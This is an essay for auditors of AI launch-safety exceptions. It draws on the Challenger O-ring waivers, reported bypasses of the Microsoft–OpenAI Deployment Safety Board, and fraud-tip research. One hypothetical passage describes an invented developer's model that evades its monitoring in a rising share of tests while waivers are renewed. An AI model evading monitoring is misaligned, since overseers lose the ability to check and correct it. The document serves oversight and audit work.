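With only six entries, each entry moves either share by 17 percentage points, so the auditor should not read much into a change from one year to the next. It is more useful to know that the company granted only two of the six more than a week before the launch. By the final week, a product team has usually told customers to expect the model, and the approver is less free to refuse. A late request can still have a good reason. For example, the bug in entry 3 may not have been found until 16 April.

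The median age is easy to misread because it can fall without any model becoming safer. All three open entries should have been closed by now. The waiver expired on 2 November, the preview ended on 15 October, and the company cancelled the sixth launch on 13 October. If someone had closed each on the right day, the ages would have been 4, 11, 13, 27, 50 and 273 days, and the median would have been 20, less than half the current figure. The median also doesn't show how old the oldest entry is, so the auditor should report that entry separately.

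Entry 2 deserves the most attention. The company renewed the waiver in May and again in August, although only one launch, in February, had used it. Nobody seems to have asked whether the translation team still needed it. No launch has relied on the waiver since it expired, but a team that assumes it is still valid could easily bypass a review.

### Safeguards, renewals and the board

Substitute safeguards are the part of an entry people are most likely to write down and then forget, because the launch goes ahead with or without them. The auditor should look for evidence that each one existed on launch day. For the voice update, the evidence is the output of the one-day biology check, with a system date before 2 February. For the customer preview, it is the list of accounts that had access.

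The auditor should be equally suspicious of closed exceptions. Gomez and colleagues expect evidence before anyone treats an audit finding as closed, and closing an exception needs evidence too. If entry 3 closed because the team repeated the tests on 30 April, the auditor should be able to open the results of those tests.

An expiry date achieves little if renewal is automatic. On NASA's list of directives, a 1997 procedure for exchange visitors' visa waivers is now due to expire in June 2029. This is harmless for visa paperwork, but a safety waiver can stay in force in the same way until nobody remembers why the rule existed. NASA's managers repeatedly waived a launch constraint before the 1986 Challenger accident.

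At each renewal, the auditor compares the new reason with the old one. Identical wording suggests that nobody reconsidered the case. A developer could require a more senior approver for each renewal, so that someone who had no part in the original decision reviews the waiver. OMB requires the chief AI officer to personally confirm each year that a waiver is still valid and reassess it if conditions change significantly. A year is too long for a frontier developer, because the same waiver could cover three generations of models before anyone checked it.

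Finally, the auditor searches the board's papers for the total number of exceptions. OMB asks for a report within 30 days of any decision to grant or revoke a waiver, with its scope, justification and evidence. A quarterly figure would probably be enough for a company's directors, as long as it includes the departures that the register missed. The invented developer should report that 5 of 60 launches had a recorded exception and 3 more should have had one. If the board hears only about the five, it will think the process works better than it does.

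### Emergency approvals

Under NASA's procedure for mission assurance rules, relief from a rule takes effect only after the right people have approved it and accepted the risk. A company that runs a live service cannot always wait for this. On the night of 7 July, the invented developer's staff found that its main model had begun giving users working code for attacks on hospital networks. They replaced it with a corrected version at 02:40 on 8 July. Leaving the old model running until an executive had read a full report would have been more dangerous.

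Even so, the duty safety officer authorised the launch by message at 02:10, before the change. The developer's rules allow this for urgent launches if a formal exception follows within three working days, and the head of safety approved the exception on 9 July. Without the officer's message, the launch would have been a bypass, however good the reason.

The September preview went through the same route. A customer wanted to show the model at a conference, the duty officer agreed by message that this was urgent, and the formal approval came on the last permitted day. The preview complied with the rules because the developer had never defined "urgent", so the auditor should report the rule as defective.

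A better rule would limit the emergency route to cases where waiting would leave people exposed to harm from something already in use. It would cover the July fix but not conferences, promised dates or competitors' releases. It could require formal approval by the end of the next working day and a review within two weeks by someone outside the team, who would also make sure the team ran the skipped tests. If either deadline passes, the release system should restrict access to the new version. It should not automatically restore the old version, which may still have the fault that caused the emergency.

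Emergency routes tend to attract ordinary work because they are faster. If a normal exception takes eight working days and an emergency one takes half an hour, a team that is a week behind schedule will sincerely feel that its problem is urgent, and the emergency route can become the usual one without anyone lying. The auditor can check for this by counting each team's emergency launches every quarter and comparing the stated reasons with the definition of an emergency. The invented developer used the route for 2 of its 60 launches, or 3%, which is not alarming, but only one of the two was a real emergency.

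Tightening the definition of an emergency will not be enough if the normal route stays slow. A developer can offer a one-day decision for low-risk exceptions, and require anyone who uses the emergency route to complete the full form afterwards, so that a faster decision doesn't reduce their paperwork.

### When people stop recording exceptions

A company that punishes exceptions will get fewer register entries, but not necessarily fewer departures. Suppose the invented developer cuts the bonus of any team that requests an exception. The next year it again has 8 departures, but teams record only 2 of them, down from 5. The share that the register captures falls from 63% to 25%, and unrecorded bypasses double from 3 to 6. The board sees fewer recorded exceptions and concludes that the policy worked.

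The federal waivers may be an example of this, although the evidence is only suggestive. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that OMB kept the previous administration's waiver process but added explicit public disclosure. An agency that wants a waiver must now justify it in writing, report it, publish a summary and confirm it every year. Some officials may have found it easier to relabel a use as not high-impact. But OMB also wants written records and public summaries of certain decisions of that kind, so relabelling does not always avoid the paperwork. Agencies may also have been slow for ordinary reasons. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. An increase might then mean that agencies had begun to take the rules seriously.

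NASA addresses the problem in its policy, which calls asking for relief "both an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements". This treats a request as information about the rule as well as about the person asking. If five teams ask to skip the same test, the test may be badly designed, and the company should fix it or drop it for everyone. This wording will not reassure an engineer whose manager complains about every request, so the auditor should ask staff what happened to the last person who made one.

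Managers can also judge a team by the share of its departures that it recorded in time. By that measure, a team with four recorded exceptions and no bypasses does better than a team with one bypass and an empty register. The penalty for hiding a departure should be clearly heavier than any consequence of asking for permission and being refused.

A more generous remedy is to waive discipline for people who report their own missed step within a few days. The launch still counts as a bypass, and the company still has to run the missing test or withdraw the model. This puts honest mistakes on the record while there is time to correct them. Teams could learn to skip steps on purpose and report them afterwards, so the offer should cover only forgotten steps, and a second report from the same team within a year should go to the board.

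## The O-ring waivers before the Challenger launch

NASA's managers recorded most of their exceptions before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, but this did not prevent the accident. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Later that year, a Presidential Commission chaired by William Rogers, often called the Rogers Commission, traced the cause to a seal in one of the booster rockets. Some of NASA's own engineers had opposed the seal's design since 1977.

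### The joint and its backup

The shuttle's two boosters were steel tubes filled with solid fuel. The contractor, Morton Thiokol of Utah, built them in sections, which workers joined at the launch site. Each of these "field joints" had two rubber O-rings to keep the burning gas inside and a layer of putty to shield the rings from the heat. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup. Similar rings sealed the joint between each booster and its nozzle.

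In a 1977 pressure test, the metal parts of a field joint bent away from each other, so the gap widened when it should have closed. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, expected it to. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and drafted two more memos in 1978 and 1979. The Commission found no reply to either.

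In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R". The R stood for redundant, meaning that both rings would have to fail before the shuttle was lost. After tests in 1982, Marshall's managers concluded that the second ring might not seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum, and on 17 December they removed the R. The new classification meant that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA required most of the shuttle's systems to survive a single failure, so the joint needed a waiver to fly. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

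The new classification was a clear warning, but many managers continued to rely on the backup seal. Glynn Lunney, who then ran the shuttle programme, testified that he had expected both seals to work except when the parts fitted unusually badly. The waiver did not mention this assumption. Much of the paperwork also kept the old label. According to the Presidential Commission, Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident. An auditor who compared the waiver with the problem reports would have found that they contradicted each other on whether the joint had a backup.

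### Damage that became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into the first O-ring of a field joint. This was the deepest burn NASA found in any field joint recovered before the accident, but nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight.

Only one of the first nine flights had a damaged field joint, but more than half did from the tenth flight, in February 1984, onward. A likely cause was the safety check in which technicians forced air between the two rings to test the seals. From the tenth flight, they routinely used a higher pressure in the field joints, which could blow holes in the putty. At ignition, hot gas then shot through the holes in narrow jets.

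Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring that had sealed. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. Managers approved the next flight based on that margin of less than 6%. They later cited a test in which a ring with 0.125 inches cut out still sealed.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Gas got past the first ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a second ring. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely, and called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Marshall's project review received an 18-page analysis. For the headquarters review on 21 February, managers cut it to a one-page chart that left out temperature. The chart gave "redundancy" as one reason for accepting the risk, although NASA had officially stopped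 claiming redundancy for the field joint two years earlier.

### Six waivers in less than six months

On 25 June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight launched that April. The first O-ring had never sealed, and gas had burned away 0.171 inches of it and 0.032 inches of the second. The maximums predicted in February were 0.070 and 0.004 inches, so the burns were about 2.4 times and 8 times as deep as predicted.

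Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal designation for a problem serious enough to justify not launching. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for each flight that followed.

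| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Ring damage found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | 81°F | Signs of heat on a nozzle ring |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | 76°F | A nozzle ring burned in two places |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | 79°F | None |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle ring burned; gas past the first ring in two field joints |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | 76°F | Rings burned in both nozzle joints; gas past one of them |
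| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | 58°F | A nozzle ring and a field-joint ring burned; gas past another nozzle ring |

Mulloy had reasons to keep flying. He believed that the old nozzle leak check had been too weak to detect a ring that was not sealing, and the project had raised the test pressure. He testified that at each review he checked whether the latest damage was within previous experience and whether the tests still supported flying. But each burned ring then counted as previous experience when he judged the next one. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round makes the player think the next is safer.

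Mulloy had also put the constraint on the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why anyone still trusted the predictions for the field joint after they had been so wrong for the nozzle. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers on 31 July 1985 that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. The Commission later multiplied the damage predicted for a field joint by the nozzle's ratio of actual to predicted damage and got 0.225 inches, nearly twice what the rings had survived in tests. When the reasoning behind one exception fails, an auditor should therefore look for other exceptions that depend on the same reasoning.

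### What senior managers knew

The Presidential Commission found that neither Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA headquarters, nor Arnold Aldrich, by then the shuttle programme manager, knew of the constraint or its six waivers. NASA's problem-reporting rules required project offices to report launch constraints to the programme manager's level, but Marshall did not. Marshall also compiled a monthly list of open problems, but sent none of these lists to Aldrich's office in 1984 or 1985.

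Headquarters knew about the damage. At a review in July 1985, Moore heard about the burned nozzle rings and was assured that the stronger leak check would deal with them. Nobody told him that the field joints already had the same check, and that damage to them had become frequent when it was introduced. On 19 August, Marshall and Thiokol showed headquarters every known case of erosion and recommended continuing to fly while they worked on a fix. The shuttle flew again eight days after this briefing. The Commission judged that the history presented there was detailed enough to require corrective action before that flight.

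### Closing the problem without fixing it

In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more, according to Thiokol's Brian Russell. On 6 December Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems. When Rogers later asked why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." His project director, Allan McDonald, sent the closure request to Marshall on 10 December, noting that a full solution would take some time. Thiokol had sketched 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. Its task force had run one hot-gas test, which suggested that the test chamber needed redesigning.

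On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff at Marshall recorded in the tracking system that the "problem is considered closed". Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the rocket motor under him, called the entry a mistake and said they had rejected Thiokol's request. They also said the constraint was missing from Challenger's readiness reviews because of the mistaken closure. But the main review took place on 15 January, eight days before the entry, which makes their explanation hard to accept as it stands. The staff may have treated an earlier entry, which recorded Thiokol's request on 18 December, as the closure. Mulloy testified that he had waived the constraint for Challenger too, but there was no record of that seventh waiver.

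### The night before the launch

On 27 January, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would move too slowly to seal the joints. In their bench tests, which moved metal plates apart as the joint would, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the plates, but a ring at 50°F lost contact and had not regained it after ten minutes. In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

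Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, was "appalled", but said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and later acknowledged that he may have said something about having to wait until April. Their criticism of the evidence had some merit, because gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly argued that the cold flight had looked much worse, but could not quantify his concern.

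Witnesses disagreed about whether Marshall asked Thiokol to reconsider. Lund recalled that Marshall's managers rejected his rationale and wanted the company to think about other points. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to go away and reconsider. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster returned to the line and recommended launching. Nobody spoke when a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

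Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly. That night the company found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail, which it could not do. He did not notice the change until several days later.

Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. No launch rule set a minimum joint temperature, so Mulloy saw nothing to waive and considered the matter settled at his own level. The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) at launch.

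The managers had compared only the flights with damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found a clear pattern. Heat had affected the field-joint rings on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the 7 affected flights would include the 4 coldest would be

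(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%.

Knowing that cold was the cause makes such a pattern easier to look for, but the calculation uses only data that NASA and Thiokol already had.

Thiokol's managers do fairly well on the six-question test for a legitimate overrule. They had authority over their company's recommendation, heard their engineers out and faxed their reasons before the launch. But Moore and Aldrich, who were responsible for the final decision, never saw the engineers' advice. An auditor would therefore treat the launch as a bypass, even though a signed recommendation was on file.

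### Vaughan's account and the Commission's

The Commission called the decision process seriously flawed. It found that NASA did not require all levels of management to consider launch constraints and their waivers, and that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves. Many readers concluded that these managers had knowingly broken rules to stay on schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same view, as she describes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and studied the three most controversial alleged rule violations in depth. She found that the actions had complied with NASA's rules. After going through a huge archive of NASA documents and interview transcripts, she concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

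Vaughan called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it and decided that the shuttle could tolerate it. When the next flight came back safely, that amount of damage seemed normal, and they judged later damage against it. An outsider who saw the whole sequence would be alarmed, but insiders saw it one flight at a time. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her work by an aviation safety consultancy, adds that the Commission mistook NASA's formal waiver process for a reckless habit of "waiving" requirements.

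Vaughan's account fits the years up to mid-1985 well. Officials with the proper authority approved the 1983 waiver, and both engineers and managers accepted the O-ring damage. Boisjoly testified that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. McDonald, who argued for a delay on the night of the teleconference, had asked Marshall seven weeks earlier to close the problem. People cynically hiding a danger would also have been unlikely to show headquarters every known case of damage.

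The launch constraint is harder to reconcile with Vaughan's account. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports her finding that NASA had a clear decision-making structure and consistently followed it. "Consistently" seems too strong, because Marshall did not report the constraint as NASA's rules required. An honest mistake is plausible, since the programme had cut its reporting requirements in 1983 and the Commission found little agreement about which of many documents applied, but Marshall still did not follow the rules. The Commission's account is therefore more convincing on where the information stopped after July 1985, and Vaughan's on why the people who had it were not more alarmed.

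### Which register tests would have caught it

Someone checking these waivers one at a time might have passed them all, since each had an engineering reason and an approver with authority. A reviewer could see the danger only by looking at the whole series, which is why the register measures include the number of renewals and the age of each waiver, as well as missing signatures.

Mulloy waived the constraint six times in 167 days without any change to the joint's design, and that count alone would have prompted questions. He had also imposed the constraint himself and was responsible for the boosters' readiness to fly. If each renewal had needed a more senior approver, the August waiver would have gone to Reinartz, the one for the 3 October launch to Aldrich, and the one for the 30 October launch to Moore. Headquarters would then have had to decide on the constraint almost three months before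 Challenger flew.

The 1983 waiver had a different defect. The Commission describes no expiry date or renewal, so a single approval covered the joint for almost three years. With a one-year limit, NASA would have had to justify the waiver again in March 1984, just after the damage became frequent, and in March 1985, just after the coldest flight. An auditor could have tested the closure even more easily, by asking for the new part or for a test showing that the old one no longer burned. Only a list of possible designs would have been available.

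Renewing a waiver for the same reason each time can also hide a rising limit. For example, an AI developer might grant a waiver for a model that evades its monitoring in 1% of tests, then renew it at 2% and again at 4%, each time because the rate is close to past experience. Each step looks small, but the accepted rate has quadrupled. The register should show the original limit beside every renewal so that the approver sees the whole change.

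NASA would not have learned from any of these tests that cold was the main danger, and the constraint applied to a different joint from the one that failed. Headquarters might have seen a list of waivers and still let the shuttle fly, as it did after the August briefing. But Moore and Aldrich would have learned from the list that the manager of the boosters had himself classed the damage as a reason not to launch.

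## Reported bypasses of the Microsoft and OpenAI safety board

In three reported episodes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, allegedly misstated an approval, failed to mention a launch and claimed an exemption that nobody had granted. All three concern a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft ("the safety board" below, as distinct from OpenAI's own board of directors). At NASA, senior managers never learned of the O-ring waivers because lower-level managers did not report them, whereas these allegations concern the chief executive himself. Much of the public evidence is second-hand.

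### The Deployment Safety Board

In October 2023, Microsoft (2023) described the joint Deployment Safety Board in its reply to a British government request for AI safety policies. Microsoft and OpenAI had established the board's processes in 2021, before any law or public commitment required them to, because they expected to need a thorough safety review before releases. They also agreed on capability thresholds at which a model was due for review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include use in a Microsoft product.

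Staff documented for the safety board how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, including through adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. Microsoft then separately reviewed the product built on the model. A Microsoft product that used a new and powerful OpenAI model should therefore have two sets of review records, the first from the joint review.

Microsoft's description of the safety board omits the members' names, how many members each company appointed, what the thresholds were, and whether one company could go ahead without the other. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who had the authority to excuse a model from review, which is the first thing to establish under the six-question test for a legitimate overrule.

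Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. If its early record-keeping was also slapdash, a missing approval from 2022 might mean that someone lost the record, not that the safety board never made a decision.

### Three features and one approval

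In late 2022 Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Ronan Farrow investigated Altman with Andrew Marantz for the New Yorker in April 2026. He says Toner asked for the documentation and discovered that the most controversial features had not been approved, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The two versions are compatible, but both may rest on Toner's recollection, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

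The closest thing to an official answer is a law firm's review of Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. OpenAI's summary of the review, quoted by Fortune (2024), states that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". But the review addressed why the directors had dismissed Altman, not whether he had described the approvals correctly. The summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust without explaining its cause, and directors can lose trust in a chief executive who misstates an approval even if they think the features are safe.

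The charge is credible but unproven. Altman may have repeated what a subordinate told him, or the safety board may have discussed all three features and approved one. Even a false statement about an approval would point to a bypass only if people gained access to the features without the required approval, which an auditor could check in the access logs.

Toner checked by asking for the approval document. A director who hears that the safety board has approved three features should ask for all three approvals, each showing the feature, version and date. A sample is not enough, because if only one of the features has an approval, a director who asks about one at random has a one-in-three chance of picking it and being wrongly reassured. Internal audit could routinely attach the approvals to the directors' papers, so that no director seems to be accusing the chief executive by asking for them.

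### The test in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without the safety board's clearance and without telling users which model they were using. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) attributes this account to the New Yorker investigation.

Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, learned of it from an employee who asked her, as she left a directors' meeting, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of Altman, quotes this passage of the New Yorker article in *OpenAI #16*. He also quotes Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, who recalled that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

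Microsoft changed its account of its tests in India. In 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". According to Madhyamam, another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft later confirmed that they had.

The 2023 statement could be accurate but leave out an important later launch. A test that began in 2020 was older than the safety board, so it could not have needed the board's clearance at the start. If Microsoft later put GPT-4 behind the same chat window, that was a new launch, because those users had not had access to that model before. Microsoft also wrote in October 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through the joint review, which could also be true if the review took place after the Indian test but before the public release. In the same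 document, Microsoft described how it had tested Bing Chat before its "limited release preview", but did not mention India in that passage.

Microsoft's confirmation is strong evidence that people in India used the model, because the company had previously denied it. The evidence that the safety board had not cleared the test is weaker, since it depends on journalists and their sources.

Altman's role is even less certain. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that nobody told its leadership at the time. Both can be true if the people at OpenAI who knew about the plan and advised against it did not tell their leaders. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's article, Mowshowitz writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test. The other accounts attribute the test to Microsoft and fault Altman for not telling the directors. An auditor would want the message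 containing OpenAI's advice and the first message telling Altman that the test had begun.

An auditor with access to the request logs could have found the launch by comparing live traffic with approvals, without waiting for a tip or for users to complain. The launch also left public traces. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before February 2023, when it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him.

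The auditor has to list every checkpoint that answered requests during the period, however little traffic it received, with the product, the country and the date of the first request. The auditor then looks for an earlier approval that covers each entry. If a search engine handles 2 million chat requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new model in one country, a report that shows only the main models would leave out 20,000 requests a day.

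OpenAI's own auditor would also have had difficulty because Microsoft ran Bing and held its logs. A developer that supplies models to a partner should contractually require the partner to report each checkpoint in use and when the first user got access to it. The contract should also let the developer's auditor check these reports against the logs, since a partner could omit an embarrassing test.

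### The claimed legal exemption

The third episode is the only one in which the main witness has described her own part under oath. It emerged in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making business. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, alleged that its leaders had made this change behind his back.

On 6 May 2026 the court played a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Kwon's account did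 not match Altman's, so as a precaution she put the model through the safety board anyway.

Murati has first-hand knowledge of both conversations, but not of what Kwon had told Altman. Altman may have lied or misunderstood a lawyer's remark. Hagey's reporting, as Mowshowitz summarises it, supports Murati, because the head lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him. Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a reason to criticise Altman. But she also criticised the directors' decision to dismiss him and called her complaints "completely management related", so she doesn't seem to have been trying to make the strongest possible case against him.

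OpenAI's general answer was that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That may explain why the case reached court, but it does not contradict Murati.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy raised a stronger challenge to Murati's account when she questioned Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former director, in October 2025. In 2023 Sutskever had sent three other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that Sutskever had never asked Kwon about it. The memo therefore doesn't independently support Murati's account.

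Hagey and the deposition identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo. There are conflicting accounts of whether it went through the safety board.

| Person | Did the model go through the safety board? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Yes, she made sure of it | Sworn testimony about her own actions |
| Ilya Sutskever | He did not know | Sworn testimony |
| Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer | No, Altman released it without a safety review | Assumed facts in questions to an expert witness |

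Molo put his version of events to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer is right that a good outcome would not excuse a bypass, but he was assuming Molo's facts, so his answer is not evidence that one took place.

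Murati's account is the best of the three because she described something she did herself. If she is right, this was at most an attempted bypass, which her check prevented. The safety board's file on GPT-4 Turbo could settle the question if it contains a decision from before the release.

### Confirming a claim with the person it came from

Murati's check may have taken only one conversation. Financial auditors do much the same when they write directly to a company's bank instead of relying on a statement the company provides. When someone justifies a missing step by citing another person, a release auditor can ask that person directly.

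The auditor first establishes who is said to have granted the exemption, when, for which model and from which requirement. The auditor then contacts that person directly, preferably before the executive does, and asks an open question such as "What did you advise about the review of this model?" A busy lawyer might simply agree if the auditor asked, "You exempted this model, didn't you?" The auditor also asks for anything the lawyer wrote at the time. Legal advice is often confidential, but the company can let its lawyers confirm the date and the conclusion.

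Suppose a product manager at the invented developer claims that the legal department exempted one of the two launches without approval. The lawyer remembers the conversation, but says she advised only that California did not require a transparency report for that model. The product manager had taken this to mean that the model needed no safety review. The launch is still a bypass even though neither of them lied.

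Even if the lawyer confirms that she granted the exemption, the auditor has to check whether she had the authority to do so. Whether an update to GPT-4 crosses a capability threshold is mostly a technical question, and Microsoft's description of the safety board does not mention that lawyers can exempt a model from review.

Checking an exemption with its supposed source is less reliable if that person depends on the executive for pay or promotion, because they may back up a false claim. Junior staff may also be afraid to ask. Murati was senior enough to question Kwon about something the chief executive had said. A release engineer might not be, so they should be able to pass the question to internal audit. The review should remain mandatory until the answer arrives, because a needless review takes some time, but relying on a false exemption puts an unreviewed model into use.

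When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in his memo, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". An auditor's report to the directors should therefore state, for each charge, whether the auditor read the document, spoke to someone who was present or heard about it from somebody else. Details change easily as people repeat them. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, Murati accuses Altman of "creating chaos", but in Bloomberg Government's account of the same testimony, she accuses Musk.

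The auditor should also record when an executive's claim about an approval turns out to be true. Altman's critics collected statements they believed to be false, so outsiders cannot tell how often he described the safety board's decisions correctly. If three out of four claims were false, the auditor would be justified in checking everything the executive says about approvals. Three false claims out of a hundred might be honest mistakes, though the auditor would still have to investigate each one.

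## Tips, hotlines and departing staff

A director learned of the test in India because an employee mentioned it to her, and WorldCom's auditors began investigating after an executive complained about his reserve. In both cases a computer system already held the evidence, but the people who could have acted on it did not know where to look. Senior staff who bypass a control can often decide what goes into the record, and sometimes who may read it, but they have less control over what a release engineer remembers.

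People can also explain why a launch had no approval. Comparing dates in the logs may show that approval was missing, but not whether the engineer forgot to ask for it or a manager told her to go ahead without it.

### What studies of fraud have found

The largest regular survey of workplace fraud comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners described 2,402 cases that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and outside audit about 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips alone exposed about

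0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 24%

of the cases, more than internal and outside audit together.

The examiners chose which cases to submit, and undiscovered frauds are missing, so the survey cannot establish what share of all frauds each method would find. It does suggest that seniority helps people hide fraud. Schemes by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for those by ordinary employees.

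Some of the survey's advice rests on weaker evidence. ACFE states that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had training and 29% did not. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so most whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference. Allowing for this, the ratio is

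(71 / 67) / (29 / 33) ≈ 1.2.

Training may well help, but by this measure the effect is small.

Organisations with a hotline lost a median of $100,000 to fraud, compared with $150,000 for those without one, and detected it in 12 months instead of 17. Well-run organisations are probably more likely to have hotlines, so hotlines may account for only part of the difference.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) used records from a company that runs hotlines for many American listed firms to compare how heavily each firm's staff used the hotline with the firm's later legal troubles. They estimated that a firm one standard deviation above the average in reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. If more reports simply meant more misconduct, the firms with the most reports should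 have faced more lawsuits. The study cannot rule out that good managers both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, but it is a good reason not to be reassured by few hotline reports.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. This is probably because health-care frauds often cheat the government, and federal law gives whistleblowers a share of any money the government recovers. Employees in other industries mostly had reasons to stay silent. Of the employee whistleblowers named in the public record, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

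### How far the fraud data apply to safety reviews

None of these percentages applies directly to bypassed safety reviews. Most of the frauds in the ACFE survey were thefts from an employer, whereas a bypass usually helps the company meet a deadline, so colleagues may sympathise and keep quiet. Customers and suppliers provided almost a third of the fraud tips because they notice missing goods and odd invoices, but someone who uses a chatbot cannot tell whether its developer skipped a test. Outside testers are the nearest equivalent, but their contracts often restrict what they may disclose. A developer should therefore open its hotline to them and state in the contract that they may use it.

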